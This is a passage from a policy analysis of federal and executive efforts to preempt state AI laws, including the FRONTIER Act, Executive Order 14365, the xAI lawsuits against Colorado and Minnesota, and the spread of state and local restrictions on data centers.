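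The July version of the FRONTIER Act resembles Washington State's ride-hailing deal more than the federal spam law. Seattle's drivers gave up the city's power to raise their pay in exchange for benefits that only the state could provide. Under the July bill, supporters of AI safety laws would give up the states' power to go further in exchange for federal assessments and emergency orders. The spam law cancelled California's stricter rule before it took effect, and the FRONTIER Act could have done the same to New York's and Illinois's laws if Congress had passed it that fall. But Congress replaced California's rule with a much weaker one, while the FRONTIER Act's standard is about as strong as the state laws or stronger.

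The drivers were better off in one respect, because they can go back to a state legislature that meets every year. Strengthening the FRONTIER Act after it passes would mean getting a new bill through both houses of Congress and past the president. Congress still hasn't added a consent rule to the spam law, so it is worth getting the details of a ceiling right before Congress passes it, particularly thresholds that can only go up.

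A floor avoids this danger but gives companies less reason to accept the deal. Uber and Lyft accepted statewide pay standards partly to get rid of local rules, whereas a floor would add federal duties and leave the differing state rules in place. Companies might still want a floor if they expected it to discourage more states from acting, but that is a weak inducement. A floor is therefore probably harder to pass than a ceiling with the same duties, and companies would have more reason to attack it afterward.

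The change in Congress somewhat improves the chances of a federal floor, since SoRelle and Walker found that Democratic Houses have been more likely than Republican ones to pass floors. One could plausibly pass the new House. It would then need votes from Senate Republicans who have been negotiating a bill that overrides state laws, and the signature of a president who ordered his attorney general to challenge those laws. A compromise might set a ceiling on a few narrow subjects, such as the timing and format of incident reports, and a floor for everything else.

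Both versions of the FRONTIER Act should be safer in court than a bare moratorium because they impose duties on private developers. This largely answers the objection that the 2025 moratorium regulated no private conduct, and the Senate draft would probably overcome that objection too. The Senate draft would let the government block a model's release, a power closer to federal control of interstate gas pipelines. But Congress set out its pipeline controls in a detailed statute, while the Senate negotiators hadn't yet agreed on how much power the government should have over AI.

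Delay in Congress helps the states. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, two days before the current bills expire. By the time a new Congress votes, the largest developers will have written frameworks and set up reporting systems to comply. An override will then save them less than it would have in 2025, although they may want it more if other states have passed stricter laws by then.

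## The executive branch's attempts to displace state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), without waiting for Congress. A year later, no court had struck down a state AI law because of the order, but Colorado had weakened the one law that the order singled out.

### What an order can and can't do

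The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal laws and treaties priority over state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the people who work for him, and the clause does not cover it. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills by executive order, holding that a president's power to act must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. Congress has given the president no power to cancel state AI laws.

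Trump's order doesn't void any state law. Its standard closing language requires agencies to stay within existing law and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. A company that California fines under SB 53 therefore couldn't use the order as a defense. The law firm ZwillGen's note *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts.

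What the president can do is direct federal lawyers, agencies and grant money. The order did this in six ways:

| Tool | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | January 10 | Created January 9; the department has backed xAI in two lawsuits |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11 | Deadline missed; no list reported |
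| Commerce Department notice on broadband money | March 11 | Deadline missed; states still waiting in late September |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement | March 11 | Proposed in July; not final |
| FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | None reported |
| Proposal for Congress | None | Published March 20 |

The last of these is the only one that could lead to an ordinary federal override, because it asks Congress for a statute. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) described the four-page framework as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. The framework sought a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would displace state laws. Broadband Breakfast reported that the privacy group EPIC called it "light on protection." Under the order, the proposal could not ask Congress to override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety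 or on states' own use of AI. Those exceptions applied only to the proposal, so the Justice Department could still challenge such laws in court.

### The Justice Department's legal theories

The attorney general's memo creating the task force, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026), gives it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. The memo repeats the order's three grounds for a challenge: the state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, existing federal regulations preempt it, or it is otherwise unlawful. The department announced a separate task force in November to police the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

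The interstate commerce argument is that a state may not control business in other states. It fits AI better than most industries, since a developer can't easily train a different model for each state. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of California's pork comes from farms elsewhere. The justices refused to strike down a law merely because it had large effects outside the state. A safety law that treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco would have a fairly strong defense.

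The preemption argument requires federal regulations that a state law could conflict with, but the federal government has no general rules for frontier AI developers. The order cites the removal of federal barriers to AI as an achievement. Deregulating an industry leaves the administration's lawyers with less federal law that could preempt state laws.

That leaves other constitutional claims, and the department chose one of these for its first case.

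### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed its AI Act, SB24-205, in 2024. It dealt with discrimination in important decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions, not with catastrophic risk. It required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included unintentional differences in outcomes between groups. Companies using the systems also had to assess their effects, tell people when a system helped make a decision about them, and offer a way to appeal.

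A hiring tool that doesn't use applicants' sex might still recommend 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, a gap lawyers call disparate impact. Under Colorado's act, a company that knew of the gap would have had to examine the tool and deal with any unlawful discrimination it found. The cause might be a variable that penalizes career breaks without predicting job performance, and removing it could make the tool both fairer and more accurate. In other cases, narrowing the gap might make the tool's predictions somewhat worse.

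Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado over its AI act on April 9, 2026. On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case, arguing that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The department said that requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact would push them to take race and sex into account. It also argued, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, that the act authorized intentional unequal treatment, without the justification the Constitution requires, by exempting systems designed to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

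The second part seems stronger, because the exemption explicitly allowed some differences in treatment. But a judge who agreed could have struck out the exemption and left the rest of the act in force. Accepting the first part would have had much wider consequences. Federal employment law has prohibited unjustified disparate impact for decades, so a ruling that a duty to avoid it is unconstitutional would put the federal rule in doubt too.

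Neither part of the department's argument is really a preemption claim, because the department argued that Colorado had broken a constitutional rule that binds every state regardless of federal AI policy. The closest match among the earlier fights is the July 2026 ruling that blocked New York City's law on removing ride-hailing drivers, which also rested on a constitutional limit. An equal-protection claim would do little against the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, because requirements to publish a safety framework or report an incident don't sort people by race or sex.

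No judge ruled on the claim. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI agreed to delay its request for a court order until the state attorney general, Phil Weiser, finished writing rules under the act. In return, Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the judge decided that request. The pause protected only xAI, so other companies still had to prepare to comply.

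On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that focuses on notifying the people affected. EPIC objected that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

### Did the lawsuit cause the rewrite?

The timing makes the lawsuit look decisive, since Polis signed the new law 35 days after xAI sued and 20 days after the Justice Department stepped in. Colorado also had reason to fear losing, because a ruling against it could have set a precedent that other states would have to contend with. Fear of such a precedent led Denton's council to repeal its fracking ban before a judge could rule.

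But the act was in trouble long before the lawsuit. Polis had signed it in 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it took effect. Technology companies and other businesses lobbied for changes. In August 2025, more than three months before Trump's order and more than seven before xAI sued, a special session postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026. The regular session ended in mid-May, so legislators who wanted to change the law before it took effect had to act that spring.

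The rewrite also suggests pressure from within the state. Legislators removed requirements that businesses disliked because of their cost. If they had worried only about the equal-protection claim, they could have dropped the diversity exemption and the duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact, and kept more of the testing.

The lawsuit probably strengthened the side that already wanted a weaker law and made it riskier for the other side to hold out. Colorado would probably have narrowed the act without it, though perhaps by less. Resistance to broad AI laws extended beyond Colorado. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that governors in several states had vetoed or derailed broad AI bills they considered too onerous, including bills on bias.

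### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

The department's second known intervention did produce a narrow ruling. In May 2026 Minnesota banned AI tools that turn pictures of real people into realistic nude images, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. Every legislator but one voted for the ban. xAI, whose Grok chatbot can edit images, sued on July 27, arguing that the law restricted too much speech. Two days later it asked the judge to block the law, which was due to take effect on August 1, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

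The Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI without becoming a party. It cited Trump's order and warned that excessive state rules could harm national security, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It also complained that Minnesota's definition of an "intimate part" was broader than the federal one, citing an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool as an example. This is a fair criticism of the drafting but a weak argument for preemption, because a state law that covers more than a federal law conflicts with it only if Congress meant the federal law as a ceiling.

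Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on September 4. He relied mainly on xAI's delay of nearly three months after the governor signed the law. He also found that xAI hadn't shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" toward the state. His order cited a study that RAINN, a group that campaigns against sexual violence, had submitted to a legislative committee. The study estimated that users of one AI image tool had made 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reported that the judge left the free-speech question for later and that the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota also thought some of the wording went too far. xAI appealed the same day.

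The ruling is little help in judging whether other state AI laws are valid, but it shows that waiting to sue can hurt a challenger. Anyone who asked a judge this month to stop New York's or Illinois's safety law from taking effect on January 1 would probably have to explain why they hadn't sued sooner.

The case also seems inconsistent with the White House's public statement that it wouldn't target state laws meant to protect children and consumers, since Minnesota's ban is plainly such a law.

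### The missing list and the broadband money

According to the law firm Baker Botts, the Commerce Department was supposed to list objectionable state laws first and then refer them to the Justice Department. The list had to include at least laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The second category could cover SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois, since they all require companies to publish safety information.

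A place on the list wouldn't change a law's legal force, but it would expose the state to a lawsuit and make it ineligible for some federal broadband money. The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in the 2021 infrastructure law. The administration cut building costs by dropping the program's preference for fiber. Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026) reports that states planned to spend $18.2 billion on connections and had an estimated $22.5 billion left over. Split evenly among the 56 states, territories and the District of Columbia, the leftover money would be about $400 million each.

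The Constitution lets Congress attach conditions to state grants that it couldn't impose as commands. In 1987, for example, the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The conditions must be clear and related to the grant's purpose, and Congress, not the president, has to authorize them. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled against an earlier Trump order that threatened the grants of cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress hadn't approved that condition.

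Senator Ted Cruz's 2025 plan to tie broadband money to a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws would have met the requirement for congressional approval. The order tries to get a similar result without Congress, and limits the condition to "the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It also instructs Commerce to explain how fragmented state AI rules threaten broadband projects, presumably to show that the condition is related to the grant. That will be hard to show, because a rule such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents doesn't make it harder to lay broadband cable.

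A second provision goes further by directing all agencies to consider making some grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. A state that accepted this condition for a five-year grant would be agreeing not to enforce its law for five years.

Nothing had come of these plans by the fall. The Commerce agency in charge, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), postponed its guidance to review comments, days before the March deadline (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In June, House members complained in a letter that states still lacked basic guidance (Office of Rep. McClain Delaney, 2026). In September, NTIA said it would spend some of the money on homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, but that further guidance would not come right away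 (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). States were still waiting at the end of that month, when senators were demanding answers (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

The delay may have deterred some AI legislation, since a state can't be sure that its law won't cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, but any such effect is hard to see. An analyst quoted in the Associated Press story said that states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois adopted its audit requirement with nearly unanimous support, and the bill's sponsor dismissed the threat: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." NTIA approved the state's main broadband plan in late August, weeks after Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, though the approval didn't cover the leftover money.

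A state might respond to the condition as California did in November, when it accepted its broadband grant but disputed federal conditions that conflicted with its telecommunications rules. Those rules include net neutrality, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally (Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

### Calls to state legislators

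The White House has also lobbied legislators directly, which requires no legal authority. The best-known case is in Utah, where Rep. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed an AI Transparency Act that would have made large AI developers publish plans for managing serious risks and protecting children. In February 2026 the White House told legislators that it opposed the bill, which didn't pass.

It is unclear how much the White House's opposition mattered, because most bills fail and Utah's legislature meets for only about seven weeks a year. But Republican legislators have much more reason to listen to a Republican president than Democratic legislators in Illinois or California do. Axios reported that the White House had intervened in several Republican-led states over AI bills, and called the approach "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole". Such intervention can stop a bill, but existing laws remain in force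 and legislators can introduce another bill the next year.

White House pressure may have made state AI rules more partisan. Before the order, Republican governors and legislators had joined Democrats in opposing the federal moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. If that pressure mostly works in Republican states, the strictest AI laws will increasingly come from Democratic ones, and Republicans in Congress will have less reason to protect those laws.

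### The FTC's theory of truthful outputs

The FTC enforces a 1914 law against unfair or deceptive business practices. The order directed the FTC's chairman to explain when that law preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. On July 1, 2026, nearly four months late, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement. Under the proposal, according to Broadband Breakfast, federal regulation implicitly overrides statutes such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

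The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers.
2. An AI model that reports what its data show is giving a truthful answer.
3. A state law against disparate impact can force a company to change that answer.
4. The changed answer misleads the people who rely on it.
5. The company can't obey both laws, so the federal one prevails.

The third and fourth steps are the weakest. In the hiring example, Colorado's act wouldn't have required the company to misstate any fact about an applicant. A ranking of applicants is a prediction, and there are usually several defensible ways to make one. Even if the company adjusted its ranking to narrow the gap, it could tell employers that it had. Nobody would then be deceived, and the company could obey both laws.

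EPIC made a more basic objection in its comments on July 31, writing that "the FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law". That may be too broad as a general claim, because a binding federal regulation can displace a conflicting state rule if Congress has authorized the agency to write it. But a policy statement, unlike a regulation, only tells companies how the commission interprets the law, and a judge could disagree.

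The proposal also came too late for its main target, the Colorado act it named, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The commission could use the same theory against another state's discrimination law, but it would have difficulty extending it to AI safety laws, because reporting a dangerous incident to a state doesn't make a model's answers less truthful.

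### The FCC's defeat and the bank regulator's success

Two earlier attempts by federal agencies to override state law without a new act of Congress had opposite results. In 2016 a federal appeals court threw out the FCC's order overriding state limits on city broadband. But the federal bank regulator's 2004 rules did displace state mortgage laws, and the Supreme Court sided with the banks in 2007.

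The proposed FCC standard for AI disclosure looks more like the 2016 case. It would be the tool aimed most directly at state AI safety laws, since the order contemplates a federal reporting standard that preempts conflicting state ones. But Congress gave the FCC authority over communications by wire and radio, and an AI model is neither a phone service nor an internet connection. The FCC would again have to base a large power on general statutory language, without the deference that courts used to give agencies.

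The 2016 ruling required a clear statement from Congress because the FCC was interfering between states and their own cities. That requirement wouldn't apply to SB 53, which governs private companies, but this helps the FCC only a little. In 2019 another appeals court struck down the FCC's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules, which also governed private companies, because the agency had disclaimed the authority to regulate broadband that way itself. The FCC won most of the cell tower cases because Congress had written specific limits on local governments for it to enforce, but Congress has written no such limits on state or local AI laws.

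The broadband condition also resembles the 2016 case, because the administration is adding something that Congress didn't put in the statute. But the FCC needed to win in court to help Chattanooga, while a threat to withhold money can work if states give in without suing.

The FTC statement is closer to the bank rules. In both cases, a regulator with authority over the companies reinterpreted an old law to displace state consumer protections. But national banks hold federal charters, and federal banking law gives them powers that states may not significantly interfere with. AI developers have no federal charter or comparable federal rights. The bank regulator also issued binding rules, which is a large part of why banks could stop following state mortgage laws. An AI company that ignored a state law because of an FTC policy statement would be taking a much bigger risk.

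Neither precedent fits the Justice Department's lawsuits well, because courts decide constitutional claims directly, whether or not Congress has delegated any power to an agency. A victory would also last longer than any agency action, since neither a new president nor an ordinary act of Congress could reverse a ruling that a state law violated equal protection.

The other tools depend heavily on who is president. Trump revoked his predecessor's AI policy, and the next president could likewise revoke Executive Order 14365, withdraw the FTC statement and drop the broadband condition. Those changes wouldn't bring back Colorado's 2024 act, which only the state's legislators or voters could restore.

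## State and federal limits on local data-center restrictions

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and sided against the industry in 40 of them. A single local vote to ban fracking, in Denton in 2014, led Texas to override such bans statewide. No state has yet passed a similar law in response to the data center votes, and several have added their own restrictions.

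### What local governments have done

Most local compute restrictions are pauses on building data centers. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to adopt one, usually while officials wrote standards. Merrillville, Indiana, chose a one-year pause to watch a project next door before deciding what to allow. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) collects 17 guides and model ordinances that officials can use during a pause. In one of them, Cuyahoga County, Ohio, warns that a developer may describe a data center vaguely as "light industrial" or a "technology park". A town whose zoning code doesn't mention data centers could approve one without realizing it.

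A local utility can also refuse service. In April 2026 the authority that supplies water around Ypsilanti, Michigan, stopped providing or promising water and sewer service to data centers for a year, according to Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*. This blocked a project by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which needed water even though a state university can often ignore a town's zoning.

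Outright bans are less common. Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, voted in June on a permanent ban, which *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) described as the state's first. Many bans cover only large sites. Four Ohio cities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 homes. A proposed ban in Mandan, North Dakota, would count the combined demand of all data centers in the city, so a developer couldn't avoid it by building several smaller ones.

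By August, more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions, which had blocked or delayed an estimated $64 billion in projects, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a law firm's note to developers. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* gives an estimate of $156 billion for 2025 alone. Both figures include projects that were only delayed, so neither is a good measure of how much construction the rules prevented.

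### Why the ballot totals differ

Ballotpedia counted 41 measures on November 3, as did CNBC, which Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes. Ohio had 21 of them and Illinois seven, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. This table uses the breakdown by Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*:

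| Result on November 3 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Full ban approved | 5 |
| Partial ban approved | 12 |
| Six-month pause approved | 3 |
| Rule on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees approved | 5 |
| Rezoning or other step toward a project rejected | 6 |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 9 |
| Proposed limit rejected | 1 |

In the last row, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review requirement for certain large developments. Excluding that measure and the nine nonbinding advisory votes, 31 of the 41 measures restricted data centers or stopped a step toward one.

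The other published total, 47, covers the year up to November 13. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) added six earlier votes, all against data centers, bringing the count against them to 46 of 47. Some writers then treated the year's total as one day's. *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (Huq, 2026), for example, gave 46 of 47 as the result of the previous week's election. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reached 50 by including three votes scheduled for December. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) counted towns rather than measures, which gives a lower number because Wilmington, Ohio, alone had four measures.

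On December 1 voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, let their city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). The vote covered two measures and brought the year's record to 46 out of 49. Rejecting the bonds wouldn't necessarily have stopped the project. Hollis, Maine, was due to vote on December 8 on a 180-day pause, and Mandan a week later on its ban.

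These results overstate how hostile the average town is to data centers, because residents who don't mind them have little reason to demand a vote. Montminy reports that 31 of the 38 measures Ballotpedia had found by September came from citizen petitions.

Opinion polls avoid that problem and still find strong opposition. Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026) cites a March Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

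Fracking was never that unpopular. Axios' *Lessons from the fracking fights* cites Pew surveys in which 60 percent of Americans opposed expanding it in 2020 and 51 percent in 2025. But Pew asked about the whole country while Gallup asked about people's own areas, and people usually object more to industry near their homes. Opinion on data centers is also very new, so it may change quickly. Christian Britschgi, who covers zoning for the libertarian magazine Reason, says that a year earlier most people had no interest in the subject and the rest were evenly split.

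### West Virginia's override

West Virginia overrode local rules on data centers before the national wave of local restrictions began. Governor Patrick Morrisey signed House Bill 2014 at the end of April 2025, and it took effect on July 11 (The Intelligencer, 2025). The law applies to "high impact" data centers that the state's commerce secretary has certified, and to certified microgrids, the private power systems that can supply them.

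*West Virginia Code §5B-2-21b* (West Virginia Legislature, 2025) bars counties and cities from limiting a certified project "in any way". The legislature declared its intent "to occupy the whole field", which is about as clear as an express override can be. Certified projects are exempt from local rules on zoning, noise, lighting and views, and from local building permits, inspections and licenses. This applies even in cities with home-rule powers.

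Local governments keep their power to tax the projects and charge them for services like fire protection. The projects must also follow the state building code, and the law protects other utility customers from paying for equipment that serves only a microgrid district. But the law sets no state limit on noise or light to replace the local ones.

West Virginia's section on certified data centers limits cities more than HB 40, the Texas fracking law, which let cities keep reasonable rules on aboveground effects. Suppose a West Virginia city limits noise to 60 decibels at the property line. It could enforce the limit against a factory but not against a certified data center next door that reaches 75. The neighbors might still be able to sue under the common law of nuisance, which the section doesn't mention, but a lawsuit would be slow and expensive.

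No court appears to have ruled on the law. Challenging its removal of local zoning power would be difficult because cities have little protection against their own state. West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy's *Five Ways HB 2014 Harms Communities Local Governments and Schools* (2025) raises constitutional questions mainly about the law's tax provisions. Opponents have turned to the legislature instead, where a bill to restore local jurisdiction went to committee in January 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026). According to a Mountain State Spotlight headline from the following month, listed by the Local Solutions Support Center, lawmakers had rejected such efforts.

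Legislators justified the override partly by citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. These are reasons to want data centers somewhere in the country, but they do little to explain why a county in West Virginia shouldn't set a noise limit.

### The "right to compute"

Montana enacted the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. It requires governments in the state to show that any restriction on the private ownership or use of computing equipment for lawful purposes is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. Courts normally reserve a test this strict for limits on fundamental rights such as free speech, while zoning rules usually only have to be reasonable.

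If a Montana town capped data centers at 25 megawatts to keep electricity bills down, courts would probably uphold the cap under ordinary zoning law. Under the new test, the town would have to convince a judge that electricity bills are a matter of health or safety and that no less restrictive rule would work, and it might well lose. A noise limit that applies to every business would have a better chance because it doesn't single out computing.

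The Montana law leaves local governments their powers but makes some uses of them much easier to challenge. It also covers the state's own rules, although a later legislature could pass a more specific law or repeal this one. New Hampshire legislators tried to avoid that weakness with a constitutional amendment, which failed. No court seems to have ruled yet on how Montana's test applies to zoning.

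Members of the Local Solutions Support Center quoted in Truthout's *As Cities Try to Regulate Data Centers, More States Work to Block* say that bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia copied a model from ALEC, the group behind the model ride-hailing act. The center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) listed 12 bills in nine states as of late April, of which two were moving and four had failed. The count also overstates the threat to data center rules, because some of the bills concern local regulation of AI itself. These include bills on foreign-made AI, according to Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026).

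Leslie Zellers, a lawyer with the center, told Truthout that an override is nearly impossible to undo once it becomes law. Repeal is rare, but Colorado has done it for fracking, minimum wages and city broadband.

### Texas counties

Texas has discouraged at least one local data-center pause without passing a new law. Officials in Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, rejected a proposed six-month pause after a state senator urged the attorney general to intervene, according to Mural. Texas counties have no general zoning power, so a county needs some other authority to halt construction. A credible threat of a lawsuit can be enough to stop a small county, and supporters of local control then have no preemption law to repeal.

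Texas cities are better placed to restrict data centers because they can zone. The proposal to let the attorney general penalize cities will also be harder to pass in 2027 because Democrats won the House in November.

### States that joined the towns

On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide pause on large data centers. It halts permits for up to a year for facilities that draw 50 megawatts or more, while the state writes rules to protect electricity customers, the environment and the power grid. Towns can still set their own limits on smaller facilities, and the state's highest court strongly protected town zoning in the *Dryden* fracking case. New York's fracking ban also began as a study period, so developers have some reason to doubt that this pause will end on time.

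Legislatures have been more cautious than the governor of New York. In April, Maine's legislature passed a pause of about a year and a half for data centers over 20 megawatts, Mother Jones (2026) reported. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt one already approved project, and said she would otherwise have signed it. Vermont's governor vetoed a similar bill. According to ION Analytics (2026), legislators in at least 14 states had tried to enact a pause by mid-June, and none had succeeded.

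Other measures have made more progress. Arizona suspended data center tax credits for three years. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) reviewed 473 state bills and found that legislators were moving away from incentives and that some bills authorized or even required local zoning of data centers. By May, critics of the industry were turning from statewide pauses to narrower rules, according to Uptime Institute's *US data center critics pivot from moratoria to regulations* (2026).

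### What Washington has done

President Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits sped up federal reviews and told the Commerce Department to offer financial support for large projects. It didn't override state permits, zoning or energy rules, as the lobbying firm MultiState points out, so developers with federal permits still need local approval.

Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, Executive Order 14365, included what MLex, a regulatory news service, called a "key carveout" for data centers. Under the order, the White House's proposal to Congress for a national AI law was not to recommend overriding state laws on data center infrastructure. But AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* notes that the carveout excludes "generally applicable permitting reforms". A federal law requiring every local government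 to decide on any large industrial project within 150 days would be such a reform. A developer who applied on the first day of a town's 180-day pause would be entitled to a decision 30 days before the pause ended.

The carveout also covers only the proposal. The order's separate plan to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws has no such exception, as the Center for American Progress observed. A state that paused data-center construction could therefore argue that its pause isn't an AI law, but it couldn't rely on the carveout. According to Center for American Progress Action, the National Conference of State Legislatures similarly warned that the House version of the 2025 moratorium on enforcing state AI laws would have displaced state authority over data-center permitting and construction.

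Congress has since focused more on the costs of data centers than on local bans. In September the House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider whether data centers should pay for the electricity costs they cause, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). A Senate Democrat blocked it because he thought it was too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill* (2026). On November 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House introduced a bill to give towns independent technical advice on proposed projects, funded through the Energy Department. Congressman Sam Liccardo argued in *New Bipartisan Bill Will Empower Communities Facing Data Center Development* (2026) that local communities should decide whether to accept data centers.

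The data-center industry still has powerful supporters in Washington. In August Trump wrote that communities that refuse data centers would end up "backwards and poor". Patteson and Merino (2026) report in *Daily on Energy* that Rep. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, firmly opposes a pause on data centers. Scott Segal of Bracewell told Bloomberg Law that the country will build data centers whatever happens locally, because "It's too important". But no bill to override local bans seems to have gained much support.

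### Do bans invite an override?

*Something Wired This Way Comes* (Zwick 2026) draws on interviews with municipal planners in five states on the Marcellus Shale, the gas field under Pennsylvania and its neighbors, and concludes that towns should treat data centers as heavy industry. Data centers and gas drilling both use a lot of water, make continuous noise, damage roads during construction and create few permanent jobs. Zwick advises towns to regulate these effects, because outright bans invite state overrides while targeted rules have lasted.

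The earlier fights only partly support Zwick's argument that local bans provoke state preemption. Texas spared many city drilling rules, but it also cancelled Austin's checks on ride-hailing drivers, which weren't a ban. West Virginia's data center law is stronger evidence against the argument, because no ban provoked it and it cancels the noise and lighting rules Zwick favors. So far, legislatures also haven't cancelled the data center bans that voters approved this year.

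That could change soon. Texas took about six months to override Denton, and the November bans are only a month old. Most legislatures return in January, and Democrats will control at least 50 of the 99 state chambers, their first majority since before the 2010 elections. Republicans also lost their supermajority in the Ohio House, and Ohio has more of the new bans than any other state. Republican legislatures have been more likely to override cities, but opposition to data centers crosses party lines, so party control may matter less for these bans.

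Courts are also less likely to strike down a data center ban than a fracking ban. Longmont lost because a state commission had detailed rules for fracking, and the city's ban made them pointless. Few states have an agency that licenses data centers, so developers have a harder time arguing that state law implies a right to build. A state that creates a licensing system, even to protect residents, may give developers that argument.

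Total bans are also vulnerable in states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan, which generally require a town to allow each lawful land use somewhere. Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone land for a data center serving Oracle and OpenAI. The developer sued, the township settled, and the $16 billion project went ahead. Towns in these states would probably do better to allow data centers in one suitable area under strict conditions, as Zwick recommends.

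Electricity prices are harder for local rules of either kind to address. Residents often cite higher bills when they oppose data centers, but a utility usually spreads its costs over a whole region, so bills may rise in a town that bans data centers because a neighboring town accepted one. Normally only the state can set rates, which is the best argument for some state control. That argument doesn't justify cancelling local rules on noise or land use, because those problems mostly stay local.

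### Who would push for an override

Drillers had more local allies than data center companies do, according to Tisha Schuller, who ran the Colorado Oil & Gas Association during the fracking fights and now advises companies on local opposition. In *The Data Center Arc Isn’t Fracking. It’s Worse*, she writes that she could call on 40,000 oil and gas workers, their families, mineral owners and car dealers, who all felt their part of the state was under attack. She knows nobody who identifies as a "data center person", though people use data centers every day without knowing it.

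Schuller sells advice on this problem, so she has a reason to make it sound serious. Northern Virginia is also something of an exception, because Loudoun County gets a large share of its tax revenue from data centers. Yet even Loudoun tightened its approval rules in 2025. Her explanation also fits the earlier cases well. Mineral owners lobbied for HB 40 and Uber could email every rider in Miami, but a data center that a town turns down has no customers there who miss it.

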